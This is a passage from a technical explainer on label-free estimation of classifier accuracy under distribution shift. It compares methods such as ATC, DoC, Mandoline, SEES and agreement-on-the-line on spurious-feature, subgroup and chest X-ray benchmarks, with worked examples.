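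The table shows how the accuracy and the estimates change under different shifts. AC and DoC treat the scores as log-odds, so rescaling the scores would change these estimates but not ATC.

| Inputs with agreeing features | Range of u | True accuracy | ATC | DoC | AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (source data) | 0.2 to 3 | 97.1% | 97.1% | 97.1% | 88.9% |
| 50% | 0.2 to 3 | 85.7% | 85.7% | 88.0% | 79.8% |
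| 0% | 0.2 to 3 | 71.4% | 71.4% | 76.5% | 68.3% |
| 90% | 0.2 to 1 | 90.0% | 95.0% | 88.8% | 80.6% |
| 0% | 0.2 to 1 | 0% | 50.0% | 67.9% | 59.7% |

ATC estimates accuracy exactly in the first three rows, where only the correlation changes. Garg and colleagues found the same in a simulation, while AC, DoC and the disagreement estimate failed. Re-weighting source data by confidence also recovered the true accuracy, but only when the bins were suitably chosen.

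In the last two rows, the invariant feature also changes. In medical terms, the new patients might have less fluid around the lungs, and so fainter signs. If the spurious feature also always indicates the wrong label, the classifier is always wrong, but ATC still estimates its accuracy at 50%.

When the features disagree, ATC accepts mistakes with u between 0.2 and 0.6 and rejects correct answers with u between 1 and 1.4. These ranges are equally wide, so the errors cancel out if u is uniform and reaches at least 1.4. If u never exceeds 1, there are no correct answers, but ATC still accepts half of the mistakes.

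Garg and colleagues state that shrinking the range of u leads to an overestimate. In this example, it does so only when the upper limit is below 1.4. With a limit of 2 and features that never agree, true and estimated accuracy are both 55.6%. With a limit of 1.2, the true accuracy is 20% and the estimate is 40%. ATC can therefore pass a test on a moderate shift but fail on a larger shift of the same kind.

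Even when the theorem applies, ATC needs enough source inputs whose features disagree, and a stronger spurious correlation leaves fewer of them. With 100,000 source examples, the theorem guarantees with 95% probability that the estimate is within 2.3 points of the true accuracy if the features agree on 90% of source inputs, but only within 7.1 points if they agree on 99%. If they always agree, the classifier makes no source mistakes, and any threshold up to 1.2 fits the source data. For a target in which the features never agree, those thresholds give accuracy estimates from 28.6% to 100%.

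### Confident mistakes in real classifiers

The theorem also depends on the classifier making no mistakes when the features agree. Real classifiers make some, and they are unsure about some of their correct answers. ATC's threshold then balances the misjudgements over the source data as a whole, but not within each group. Let a be the share of inputs with agreeing features. For each group, let b be ATC's overestimate within that group. The overall overestimate is

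ATC − true accuracy = a · b(agree) + (1 − a) · b(disagree)

This is zero at the source value of a, so if b(disagree) is positive, b(agree) must be negative. ATC then overestimates accuracy when inputs with disagreeing features become more common and underestimates it when they become rarer, even if nothing else changes.

An answer's margin is its confidence score if it is correct and minus that score if it is wrong. Suppose, for example, that margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 2 when the features agree and −0.5 when they disagree. The classifier is then right on 97.7% of inputs with agreeing features and 30.9% of the others. If 90% of source inputs have agreeing features, the ATC threshold is about 0.5. When the features never agree in the target data, ATC estimates an accuracy of 65.6%, but the true accuracy is 30.9%. When they always agree,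 it estimates 93.9%, but the true accuracy is 97.7%.

Jones and colleagues found many confident mistakes of this kind in real data. They studied selective classification, in which a classifier declines to answer when its confidence is below a threshold. Their five datasets each pair a label with a feature that misleads standard classifiers:

| Dataset | Label | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | hair colour | gender |
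| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land in the background |
| CheXpert-device | fluid around the lung | a support device, such as a chest tube |
| CivilComments | toxicity | a mention of Christianity |
| MultiNLI | whether one sentence follows from another | negation words |

Jones and colleagues grouped examples by label and spurious feature, then measured each group's accuracy as they raised the confidence threshold. Overall accuracy rose on every dataset, but the classifiers made a disproportionate number of confident mistakes in the group with the lowest accuracy.

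The CelebA classifier was right less than half the time in its worst group, and its accuracy there fell further as the confidence threshold rose, because it was wrong more often when it was more confident. On Waterbirds, CheXpert-device and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when the classifier answered only the half of all inputs it was most confident about, while accuracy in the second-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

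Jones and colleagues also proved conditions under which the pattern in CelebA should occur. If a group's margins are symmetrically distributed and satisfy a condition that normal distributions meet, raising the threshold increases the group's accuracy if that accuracy starts above 50% and decreases it if it starts below 50%. Their experiments did not test accuracy estimators, but ATC counts every answer above its threshold as correct, so it is likely to overestimate accuracy on a target dominated by a group that starts below 50%.

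### Chest X-rays with an artificial marker

Flühmann and colleagues tested the estimators by adding a spurious feature, two vertical white bars, to images from CheXpertPlus, a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays. They trained a classifier to detect fluid around the lungs. In the majority cases, images with fluid had the bars and images without fluid did not. In the minority cases, this was reversed. Majority cases made up 80% of the training and validation images, so the classifier could gain accuracy by using the bars.

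The researchers then built test sets of 1,000 images in which the share of majority cases ranged from 0% to 100%. They kept the proportion of patients with fluid constant, so that a change in class frequencies would not affect the results, and averaged over 50 test sets at each step.

As minority cases became more common, all the estimates fell, but by less than accuracy did. They were too high when minority cases dominated and too low when majority cases were more common than in the source data, as the calculation for two groups predicts. The classifier was less confident when the bars conflicted with the rest of the image, but its confidence dropped less than its accuracy.

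ATC did best overall. Flühmann and colleagues suggest that AC and DoC suffered from the sharp rise in calibration error on minority cases. The result supports using the estimates to detect such a decline, but not to decide whether the remaining accuracy is acceptable.

Accuracy can be misleading when a disease is rare, so the study also covered other measures. Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of patients with the disease whom the classifier finds. A simple way to estimate either is to substitute it for accuracy in ATC or DoC. Flühmann and colleagues proposed versions that use separate thresholds or corrections for positive and negative predictions, then estimate the numbers of true and false positives and negatives.

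They compared these methods on real differences between hospitals, using three X-ray collections, CheXpertPlus, PadChest and NIH. On each collection, they trained classifiers for fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart and a collapsed lung, and estimated each classifier's performance on the other two. The table gives the MAE in percentage points.

| Estimator | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
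| AC | 6.4 | 47.6 | 12.4 |
| DoC | 6.8 | 19.2 | 14.6 |
| ATC | 6.4 | 23.6 | 16.0 |
| DoC, separate by prediction | 3.6 | 15.5 | 18.8 |
| ATC, separate by prediction | 2.8 | 14.8 | 10.5 |

Treating positive and negative predictions separately roughly halved the error for accuracy, but even the best estimates of precision were off by about 15 points. So a method can estimate accuracy closely without giving doctors a good idea of how far to trust a positive result. AC's error for precision was almost as large on images from the classifier's own collection, so the shift was not the main cause of that error. Separate treatment made little difference with the white bars, because the bars affected positive and negative predictions similarly.

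The separate versions did not solve the problem of changing disease frequency either. Recall and specificity (the share of healthy patients whom the classifier clears) do not depend on how common the disease is, and both stayed constant as Flühmann and colleagues varied the share of patients with fluid. The simple versions of ATC and DoC estimated both well, but the separate versions' estimates wrongly changed with the disease frequency. Precision does depend on frequency, and the separate versions followed its changes better than the simple versions did, but their errors were still high.

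Flühmann and colleagues recommend combining the estimates with methods that detect and identify shifts, because the estimates' reliability depends on the kind of shift. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* describes a newer estimator, MOVAL, as designed mainly for changes in how hospitals acquire images, and as able to inform safe deployment but not guarantee it.

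### Tests on birds, faces and text

Evidence from the standard benchmarks for spurious correlation is less direct. *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization* (2023) reports results for an ordinary classifier on Waterbirds, where most training images show waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. Its accuracy fell from 96.0% on images with the training mix to 84.9% on the test mix, and its calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 3.4% to 16.4%. Calibration error limits how far AC can be from the true accuracy but does not give the direction of the error. The figures therefore show that AC was no longer justified on the test mix, but they do not show how wrong it was.

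On CivilComments, Garg and colleagues estimated accuracy for comments that mention particular groups of people. The estimates were off by an average of about 7 points for ATC and 11 for AC and DoC.

*Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) examines how much an analyst gains by knowing what has changed. Its method, also called Mandoline, re-weights labelled source data using "slices", which are simple yes-or-no properties of an input, such as whether a photograph is blurry. The analyst has to choose the slices but does not need target labels.

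Mandoline worked well when the slices captured the whole change. Chen, Goel and colleagues increased the share of blurry CelebA photographs from 1% to 30%, which lowered a gender classifier's accuracy. Mandoline's estimate was within 0.16 points of the true accuracy. On CivilComments, they changed how often comments mentioned groups such as women or men, and the error was 0.12 points. Identifying these mentions with a crude keyword search worked about as well as using human annotations.

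A harder test than changing how common a property was changed how well it predicted the label. Many models that judge whether one sentence follows from another rely on shared words. A classifier that answered "follows" whenever the second sentence reused words from the first would be right on 98.3% of such pairs in SNLI, a standard training set for this task, and 50% in HANS, a dataset designed to expose this shortcut.

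Chen, Goel and colleagues moved 1% of HANS, with its labels, into the source data and estimated accuracy on the rest. The error depended heavily on the slices:

| Slices | Estimation error |
|---|---|
| Shared words | 16.9% |
| + likely signs that the second sentence does not follow | 11.8% |
| + sentence structure | 6.9% |
| + the classifier's uncertainty | 5.9% |
| + output of a second model that separates source from target | 0.6% |

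Identifying the spurious feature was not enough, because re-weighting by shared words makes pairs that share words more common but doesn't change the proportion of each label among them. Slices that helped to distinguish the two labels reduced the estimation error, and a model that could pick out the HANS examples almost removed it. That success relied on labelled HANS examples in the source data. Chen, Goel and colleagues describe the task as extremely challenging without them, because SNLI has so few examples in which the spurious feature fails to predict the label.

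A spurious feature can distort an accuracy estimate even when the classifier ignores it. In a simulation, Chen, Goel and colleagues added an irrelevant feature that was rare in the source data but present in every target input. Ordinary re-weighting on all features relied on the few source examples that had the feature. Its error could exceed the difference between source and target accuracy, so the unadjusted source accuracy would have been a better estimate. Their method, Mandoline, avoided this problem by leaving the feature out of its slices.

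### Using labels for the spurious feature

An analyst can do more if the source data record the spurious feature as well as the label. *Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) treats each combination of label y and spurious feature z as a group. It assumes that the groups may become more or less common, but that the distribution of inputs within each group stays the same. This is label shift with the pair (y, z) as the label. Ordinary label shift, which uses y alone, does not hold, because images of sick patients change on average if fewer of them have chest tubes. Covariate shift does not generally hold either, because a chest tube in an ambiguous image no longer implies the same probability of disease.

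Sun and colleagues estimate the new group proportions from unlabelled target data:

1. Train a model on source data to predict y and z together, and calibrate its probabilities.
2. Start with the source proportions of the groups.
3. Use the current proportions to compute how likely each target input is to belong to each group.
4. Average these probabilities over the target data to obtain new proportions, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until they stop changing.

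They use the result to improve predictions, but the same assumption also gives an accuracy estimate for a fixed classifier:

target accuracy = sum over groups of (target share of the group) × (source accuracy in the group)

In the two-feature model, the classifier is right on 100% of inputs whose features agree and 71.4% of inputs whose features disagree. If the features disagree on 60% of target inputs, the estimated accuracy is 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 71.4% = 82.9%, which is correct.

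*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves a related result for when an analyst can see each target input's group, such as whether a patient has a chest tube. If only the disease frequency within each group changes, unlabelled target data and source labels are enough to identify the classifier's error. The analyst gets the classifier's true and false positive rates in each group from source data and only has to estimate the new disease frequencies.

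Both results add an assumption that resolves the ambiguity behind Garg and colleagues' impossibility theorem, but neither holds if inputs change within a group. In the two-feature model, if u shrinks to between 0.2 and 1 and the features never agree, the estimated accuracy is 71.4% even when the group proportions are known exactly, while the true accuracy is 0%. The proportions are also hard to estimate if the model in step 1 has learned the shortcut. Sun and colleagues warn that such a model is hard to adapt even after calibration, so they change its training to counteract the source correlation.

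An analyst who does not know the spurious feature may be able to find candidates in unlabelled data. *SPELUNKA* (2026) introduces a tool that uses captioning models to extract recurring elements from images. On Waterbirds, it picked out water, ocean, trees and forest without any labels for the birds or backgrounds. Measuring how such features affect accuracy still requires labelled examples in which they point to the wrong label.

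Developers can also reduce the classifier's reliance on the feature, which makes its accuracy easier to predict. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains a classifier to minimise its loss on the group where that loss is highest. Jones and colleagues found that it made margin distributions much more similar across groups. If the distributions were identical, the ATC threshold would balance within each group, and a change in the spurious correlation would not bias the estimate.

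*SAGE* (2026) lists recent Waterbirds results for methods that use group labels. Group DRO reached an average accuracy of 92.0% and a worst-group accuracy of 89.9%, while DFR reached 93.3% and 92.9%. Apart from sampling error, a classifier that is right at least 92.9% of the time in every group will be at least that accurate on any mix of those groups, however the spurious correlation changes. This guarantee doesn't depend on the classifier's confidence, but it requires labelled examples of every group and holds only while the distribution of inputs within each group stays the same.

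## What happens when the mix of groups changes or new groups appear?

Label-free estimates are much more reliable when familiar groups become more or less common than when the target data contain groups absent from training. The analyst can measure the classifier's accuracy on each familiar group from labelled source data, and then only has to estimate the new proportions. A new group has no labelled source data, so any estimate of the classifier's accuracy on it depends on an assumption.

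### Familiar groups in new proportions

Suppose a hospital's classifier is right for 95% of adults and 60% of children, and that both figures stay the same wherever the hospital uses it. Overall accuracy then depends only on the mix of patients:

accuracy = (share of adults × 95%) + (share of children × 60%)

| | Share of children | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source data | 10% | 91.5% | 60% |
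| Clinic A | 40% | 81.0% | 60% |
| Clinic B | 2% | 94.3% | 60% |

The clinics know their patients' ages, so they can calculate these accuracies without labels. This method is called importance re-weighting by group. At clinic A, each child in the source data gets a weight of 4 and each adult a weight of 2/3.

The CelebA experiment described earlier is a real case with two groups, sharp and blurry photographs. Chen, Goel and colleagues found that the gender classifier was right on 97.5% of sharp photographs and 91% of blurry ones, so its accuracy fell from 97.4% to 95.6% as blurry ones became more common. Mandoline estimated the new accuracy closely by re-weighting by blur alone. Kernel mean matching, a standard method that re-weights by all of an image's features, was off by 1.76 percentage points, no better than assuming that accuracy had not changed.

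Re-weighting makes the estimate noisier. If the hospital has 1,000 labelled source images, only 100 of them show children, and those 100 carry 40% of the weight in the estimate for clinic A. The standard error rises from 0.9 points on the source mix to 2.0 points on clinic A's mix.

### Finding the groups that matter

Analysts often don't know which groups to re-weight by. Chen, Goel and colleagues show that Mandoline's user-chosen slices only need to capture properties that both change between source and target and affect the classifier's accuracy. The method also assumes that the probability of each label given an input stays the same, and that every combination of relevant properties in the target data also occurs in the source data. The error of the estimate then has three parts:

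error ≤ relevant changes that the slices miss + uncorrected mistakes in the slices + sampling error

More source data reduce only the sampling error, which also grows with the largest weight.

Even generic slices, based only on a model's predicted class and its uncertainty, can help. Chen, Goel and colleagues used them to estimate the accuracy of eight models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. On MultiNLI, which covers many more kinds of text than the source data, the estimates had an average error of 3.6 points and a largest error of 5.9, compared with 6.2 and 15.6 for the unadjusted source accuracy. For models trained on film reviews, slices based on uncertainty alone gave average errors of 0.2 to 4.7 points on four other collections of text, including a set of Twitter messages on which accuracy fell by up to 23 points. Because these slices depend on the model's uncertainty,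 the estimates can fail in the same way as other confidence-based ones.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, try to find the relevant features automatically. They assume sparse joint shift, under which the label and a few features may change together in any way. The other features must keep the same distribution for any given label and values of the shifted features:

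pₜ(other features | shifted features, y) = pₛ(other features | shifted features, y)

Label shift is the special case in which no features shift. Covariate shift limited to a few features is another special case.

One case study uses data on COVID-19 tests. In the source data, 40% of older people and 40% of younger people test positive. In the simulated target data, 80% of older people and 50% of younger people do. An older person in the source data who tests positive should therefore get a weight of 2 (80/40), and one who tests negative a weight of 1/3 (20/60).

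Other features can reveal the new infection rates even though the target labels are missing. Suppose 70% of infected older people have a cough, compared with 10% of uninfected older people. If the share of older people with a cough rises from 34% to 58%, their infection rate must have risen from 40% to 80%. If coughs were equally common in infected and uninfected people, the share with a cough would not reveal the infection rate. Chen, Zaharia and Zou prove a general version of this condition, in which the features that have not shifted must distinguish the labels well enough. Their guarantee no longer holds if more than half of the features may shift.

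Their method, SEES, searches for a small set of features and the weights on them that make the source data resemble the target data. In the case study it correctly identified age as the shifted feature:

| Method | Estimated fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| SEES | 16.7 points |
| A method that assumes label shift | 26.3 points |
| A method that assumes covariate shift | 1.6 points |
| True fall | 15.5 points |

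On three datasets with real differences between states or years, two versions of SEES had typical errors of 1.7 to 3.0 points, compared with 2.1 to 5.2 points for the two older methods. On insurance data, however, one version of SEES was slightly less accurate than the label-shift method. Errors tended to grow as more features shifted.

Later work has questioned and extended the approach. *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* (2023) points out inconsistencies in the original algorithms that could keep them from finding the best solution. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) argues that matching a few well-chosen statistics of the target data is enough, so an analyst does not need the full set of weights. It is designed for features with a clear meaning, such as columns in a table, where a change in age may affect only one column. It is not designed for images, where a change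 in dog breed affects pixels all over the image.

### Accuracy in the worst group

A correct estimate of overall accuracy can hide very poor results for one group. Clinic B has the highest overall accuracy in the example above because it sees few children, but the classifier is still wrong for 40% of them. If a group makes up a share s of the target data and overall accuracy is A, the group's accuracy can be as low as

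1 − (1 − A)/s, or zero if this is negative

At clinic B, an overall accuracy of 94.3% would be possible even if the classifier were wrong for every child.

*Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) reports that ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 69.1% on Waterbirds, 63.2% on CivilComments, 57.6% on CelebA and 41.7% on CheXpert. *ProME* (2026) explains that average accuracy hides such failures, and that measuring worst-group accuracy requires knowing each example's group.

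Applying a label-free estimator to each group separately doesn't solve the problem. In the earlier example with normally distributed margins, ATC's estimate is exact for the source data as a whole but more than twice the true accuracy for inputs whose features disagree.

If group accuracies stay the same, the analyst can measure them on labelled source data and take the lowest. If they may have changed, it helps to have at least some target labels. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) combines labelled and unlabelled examples to learn how likely each label is, given the scores of several models. It then applies those probabilities to the members of each group. In a test on hospital records, this reduced the error of performance estimates by a factor of 5.3 for groups defined by sex, 2.6 for race and 2.4 for age, compared with using the labelled examples alone.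 But the group estimates would be biased if the same scores implied different probabilities in different groups.

*Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) estimates, without target labels, how well a model separates positive from negative cases in a target population with a new mix of groups. The estimate relies on an assumption about how groups and labels shift together, and it covers the target population as a whole, not the worst group. Little work so far seems to address estimating worst-group accuracy without any target labels.

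### Groups absent from training

Re-weighting cannot help with a group that has no source examples. Suppose groups with source examples make up 70% of the target data and the classifier is right on 90% of them. Overall accuracy could be anywhere from 63%, if the classifier is always wrong on the new groups, to 93%, if it is always right. If all the target data come from new groups, accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

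*BREEDS* (2020) introduced benchmarks for testing classifiers on new subgroups of familiar classes. It uses ImageNet's class hierarchy to combine narrow classes, such as breeds of dog, into broad ones. A network learns the broad classes from some of the narrow classes and is then tested on others. Human participants had little trouble with these changes, even when classifiers failed.

Garg and colleagues included four BREEDS datasets in their benchmark of label-free estimators. For each dataset, they created 99 target sets with familiar subpopulations and 99 with novel ones. Both collections contained the same kinds of corruption and re-collected images, so comparing them shows how much the novel subpopulations add to the error. They did not pre-train the networks on ImageNet or any other data, because ImageNet pre-training would have included the supposedly novel subpopulations.

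The table gives the MAE in percentage points after temperature scaling, averaged over four training runs. "Re-weighting" means re-weighting by confidence bins, which amounts to using Mandoline without knowing what has changed. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

| Source data | Shift | Re-weighting | AC | DoC | Disagreement | ATC (confidence) | ATC (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
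| CIFAR-10 | re-collected | 5.7 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | corrupted | 10.2 | 11.9 | 11.1 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | corrupted | 11.5 | 13.1 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet-200 | re-collected, drawn | 8.2 | 8.6 | 7.8 | 5.1 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet-200 | corrupted | 12.9 | 13.4 | 12.4 | 5.4 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| ImageNet | re-collected, drawn | 6.5 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
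| ImageNet | corrupted | 10.1 | 8.5 | 7.9 | 6.3 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | later years, regions | 4.3 | 12.8 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Cell images (RxRx1) | new experiments | 5.7 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Amazon reviews | new reviewers | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| CivilComments | groups mentioned | 10.8 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 16.7 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| MNIST | other digit images | 16.0 | 14.8 | 14.6 | 24.4 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
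| Entity-13 | familiar | 11.1 | 10.9 | 10.5 | 10.7 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| Entity-13 | **novel** | 22.0 | 21.6 | 21.2 | 20.6 | 10.3 | 6.6 |
| Entity-30 | familiar | 14.5 | 14.3 | 13.5 | 12.9 | 7.8 | 7.6 |
| Entity-30 | **novel** | 26.9 | 26.3 | 25.4 | 23.2 | 14.3 | 10.6 |
| Living-17 | familiar | 11.1 | 10.5 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Living-17 | **novel** | 27.0 | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 14.5 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26 | familiar | 17.2 | 16.1 | 15.6 | 16.6 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
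| Nonliving-26 | **novel** | 31.5 | 29.9 | 29.3 | 29.6 | 20.1 | 18.3 |

Novel subpopulations roughly doubled the error of most methods. The entropy version of ATC was the most accurate on all four datasets, but its errors ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points. AC, DoC and the disagreement estimate had errors of about 21 to 30 points. Results were similar with a second network architecture, where the entropy version of ATC had errors of 9.9 to 15.7 points.

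Garg and colleagues give ATC's MAE as 0.4 to 5.8 points across CIFAR, ImageNet, MNIST and the WILDS datasets (FMoW, RxRx1, Amazon and CivilComments). That range leaves out the CivilComments result, which was ATC's worst on any dataset outside BREEDS. CivilComments is also the part of the benchmark closest to estimating accuracy group by group.

The small errors on MNIST also call for some caution. The error averaged 2.4 points over three target sets, so it was at most about 7 points on the one made up of photographs of house numbers. But Roschewitz and Glocker found that ATC's error on that same shift averaged 50 points. ATC's accuracy on a given shift can evidently depend heavily on the networks being tested.

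The disagreement estimate was second only to ATC on corrupted images but by far the least accurate method on Amazon reviews, CivilComments and MNIST.

### Correcting DoC with labels from other shifts

Garg and colleagues tested the regression version of DoC on BREEDS by fitting a line between DoC's estimates and the true accuracies on familiar subpopulations, and then applying it to novel ones. On Living-17, the correction reduced the MAE on novel subpopulations from 24.4 to 13.3 points. ATC had an error of 10.2 points without any correction. (These figures differ somewhat from those in the table above, even where the method is the same.)

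The correction fell short because DoC related to accuracy differently for novel subpopulations. For example, suppose that when DoC estimates 80% accuracy, the true accuracy is 70% on familiar breeds but 55% on novel ones. A line fitted on the familiar breeds would lower the estimate to 70%, still 15 points too high for the novel ones. Labels from the wrong kind of shift can therefore remove only part of the error and leave an analyst too confident in the corrected estimate.

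Corrected DoC had a slightly larger error than ATC on Entity-13 (8.6 points against 8.0) and Entity-30 (12.3 against 10.2), but a slightly smaller one on Nonliving-26 (18.1 against 19.4). An error of 18 points is still too large for most decisions about whether to use a classifier.

### Checking how varied the predictions are

Another response is to measure dispersity, which is how evenly a classifier spreads its predictions over the classes. Deng, Suh and colleagues (2023) proposed the nuclear norm in *Confidence and Dispersity Speak*. They estimated accuracy from it by fitting a line to results on artificially corrupted images with known labels. The nuclear norm did best in the later comparison by Deng, Tu and colleagues.

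For one network trained on bird species, the nuclear norm explained 98.7% of the variation in accuracy across test sets, compared with 35.1% for ATC. But most of these test sets changed the quality or style of the images, so the result provides little evidence about novel subpopulations.

A simple case shows why the method needs the true classes to be roughly balanced. If a classifier is completely certain of every prediction, its normalised nuclear norm is

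score = sum over classes of √(pₖ / K)

where K is the number of classes and pₖ is the share of predictions for class k. With two classes, an even split gives a score of 1 and a 90–10 split gives 0.89. Consider two classifiers that both predict a 90–10 split:

- The first classifies data in which 90% of the inputs really belong to one class, and it is always right.
- The second classifies data in which the classes are equally common, so it must be wrong on at least 40% of inputs.

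Both get a score of 0.89, although the first has an accuracy of 100% and the second at most 60%.

Deng, Tu and colleagues tested this weakness by making some ImageNet classes rarer than others. The nuclear norm, COT and similar measures became less reliable when the rarest class had less than 40% as many images as the most common one. AC and DoC tracked accuracy at every level of imbalance. Measures based only on the spread of predictions did poorly throughout.

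The same trade-off appeared when the measures were used to rank different models on one target dataset. On tissue images from a new hospital, the nuclear norm's ranking had a correlation of 0.77 with the true ranking, compared with 0.11 for ATC and 0.05 for DoC. On camera-trap photographs, where some animals are much more common than others, DoC did slightly better than the nuclear norm (0.91 against 0.88). A measure based only on the spread of predictions had a correlation of −0.42, so it tended to rank better models lower.

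An analyst who knows the true class proportions could compare the predictions with those proportions instead of with an even split. Both papers suggest this for future work.

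## When do separately trained models agree on the same wrong answers?

Separately trained models often agree on wrong answers when they rely on the same misleading feature, and the disagreement estimate then counts those answers as correct. It works only if the second model makes enough different mistakes. With two classes, two models differ on an input exactly when one is right and the other is wrong, so

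disagreement = first model's error + second model's error − 2 × (share of inputs both get wrong)

If two binary classifiers have the same error rate, their disagreement rate equals it only when they share exactly half of their mistakes. Suppose two X-ray classifiers are each wrong on 200 of 1,000 images. If they share 100 of those mistakes, they disagree on 200 images, and the estimated error is 20%, which is correct. If they share 180, they disagree on only 40 images, and the estimate is 4%. With more than two classes, models can also disagree when both are wrong, so they can be wrong on more of the same inputs before the estimate becomes too low.

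### Calibration of the ensemble

Jiang and colleagues' explanation for why disagreement often matches error is that the ensemble of models is calibrated. To see what happens without calibration, take a group of inputs for which a share q of the models predicts class 0, and let r be the share that really belongs to class 0. Then

average error − disagreement = (2q − 1)(q − r)

Calibration means that q = r, which makes the difference zero. Suppose that 80% of the models predict fluid for a group of X-rays. Two random models disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of these images, whatever the images really show:

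| Images in the group that show fluid | Average error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (calibrated) | 32% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% | 32% |
| 10% | 74% | 32% |

A chest tube could produce the result in the last row. If most of the models use the tube as a sign of fluid, their predictions can be calibrated at a hospital where patients with tubes usually have fluid. At a hospital where most patients with tubes no longer have fluid, the models disagree as often as before but are wrong far more often.

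Jiang and colleagues prove that the gap between average error and average disagreement cannot exceed a measure of the ensemble's calibration error. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, this limit was 9.8 points for networks that differed only in their starting weights, and the actual gap was 3.0 points. For networks that were also trained on separate images, the limit was 4.4 points and the gap was 1.2. These networks disagreed more than the first group (34.8% against 30.7%) although their error was almost the same, so sharing training data made networks share more mistakes.

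They also tested pre-trained networks on PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. Disagreement roughly matched error for most combinations of source and target. The exceptions were photographs to cartoons, photographs to sketches, and sketches to photographs.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, argue that the theorem nearly restates its own assumption. The disagreement rate is the error the ensemble would have if its probabilities were correct, and the theorem assumes they are correct when it assumes calibration. Kirsch and Gal also call the approach circular, since the labels needed to check calibration could be used to measure accuracy directly.

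Kirsch and Gal then measured calibration for 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10, testing them on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet pictures of the same classes. Calibration was worse overall on CINIC-10, and on both datasets it worsened as they included inputs on which the networks disagreed more. The theoretical guarantee is therefore weakest where disagreement is high. But the actual gap between error and disagreement levelled off, and error rose almost linearly with disagreement. Kirsch and Gal conclude that calibration doesn't explain this pattern.

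*ODP-Bench* (2025) found a similar pattern on artistic versions of ImageNet classes and on cell images from new experiments. Calibration was poor on both, yet agreement had rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.98 with performance. But a rank correlation, like R², doesn't show whether the estimates are too high.

### Two classifiers that share a spurious feature

The two-feature example from the section on spurious features shows how little two classifiers can disagree. The first classifier gives both features a weight of 1. The second gives the invariant feature a weight of 1 and the spurious feature a weight of 1.1. When the features point to different labels, the first classifier is wrong if u, the strength of the invariant feature, is below 1, and the second is wrong if u is below 1.1. They give different answers only when u is between 1 and 1.1.

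| Inputs with agreeing features | Range of u | First classifier's error | Second classifier's error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (source data) | 0.2 to 3 | 2.9% | 3.2% | 0.4% |
| 0% | 0.2 to 3 | 28.6% | 32.1% | 3.6% |
| 0% | 0.2 to 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The second classifier repeats every mistake of the first, so the estimate is already much too low on source data. A developer with source labels would notice this and might multiply the disagreement by eight to match the first classifier's source error. This correction gives the right answer in the second row, where only the spurious correlation has changed. It fails in the third row because both classifiers are always wrong in the same way, so their disagreement is zero and multiplying it by eight still gives zero.

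### Agreement-on-the-line in practice

Agreement-on-the-line can tolerate some shared mistakes, because it uses agreement only to learn how source results translate into target results. Baek and colleagues' more accurate version, ALine-D, works as follows:

1. Measure each model's accuracy on labelled source data, and each pair's agreement on source and target data.
2. Apply the probit function Φ⁻¹ to these figures, and fit a straight line with slope a to target agreement against source agreement.
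3. For each pair of models, estimate the average of their transformed target accuracies:

   average target accuracy = target agreement + a × (average source accuracy − source agreement)

4. Find the individual accuracies that best fit all these pairwise averages, and convert them back to percentages.

For the linearity check, Baek and colleagues call a fit strong if it explains at least 95% of the variance and weak if it explains 75% or less. The table gives the MAE in percentage points for some of their datasets.

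| Target data | Agreement on a line? | ALine-D | ALine-S | ATC | Disagreement estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-collected CIFAR-10 images (CIFAR-10.1) | yes | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| Re-collected ImageNet images | yes | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| Satellite images | yes | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| Cell images | yes | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 8.7 |
| Tissue images (Camelyon17) | no | 5.5 | 8.3 | 11.9 | 6.8 |
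| Camera-trap photographs | no | 5.0 | 6.0 | 12.1 | 7.4 |

The check worked on these datasets, since the estimates were worse where agreement was not linear. Baek and colleagues say ALine-D outperformed earlier methods even there, but AC was slightly more accurate on camera-trap photographs (4.5 points).

Instead of training several models, a developer can save copies of one network at different stages of training. Baek and colleagues tried this and got average errors of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on re-collected ImageNet images.

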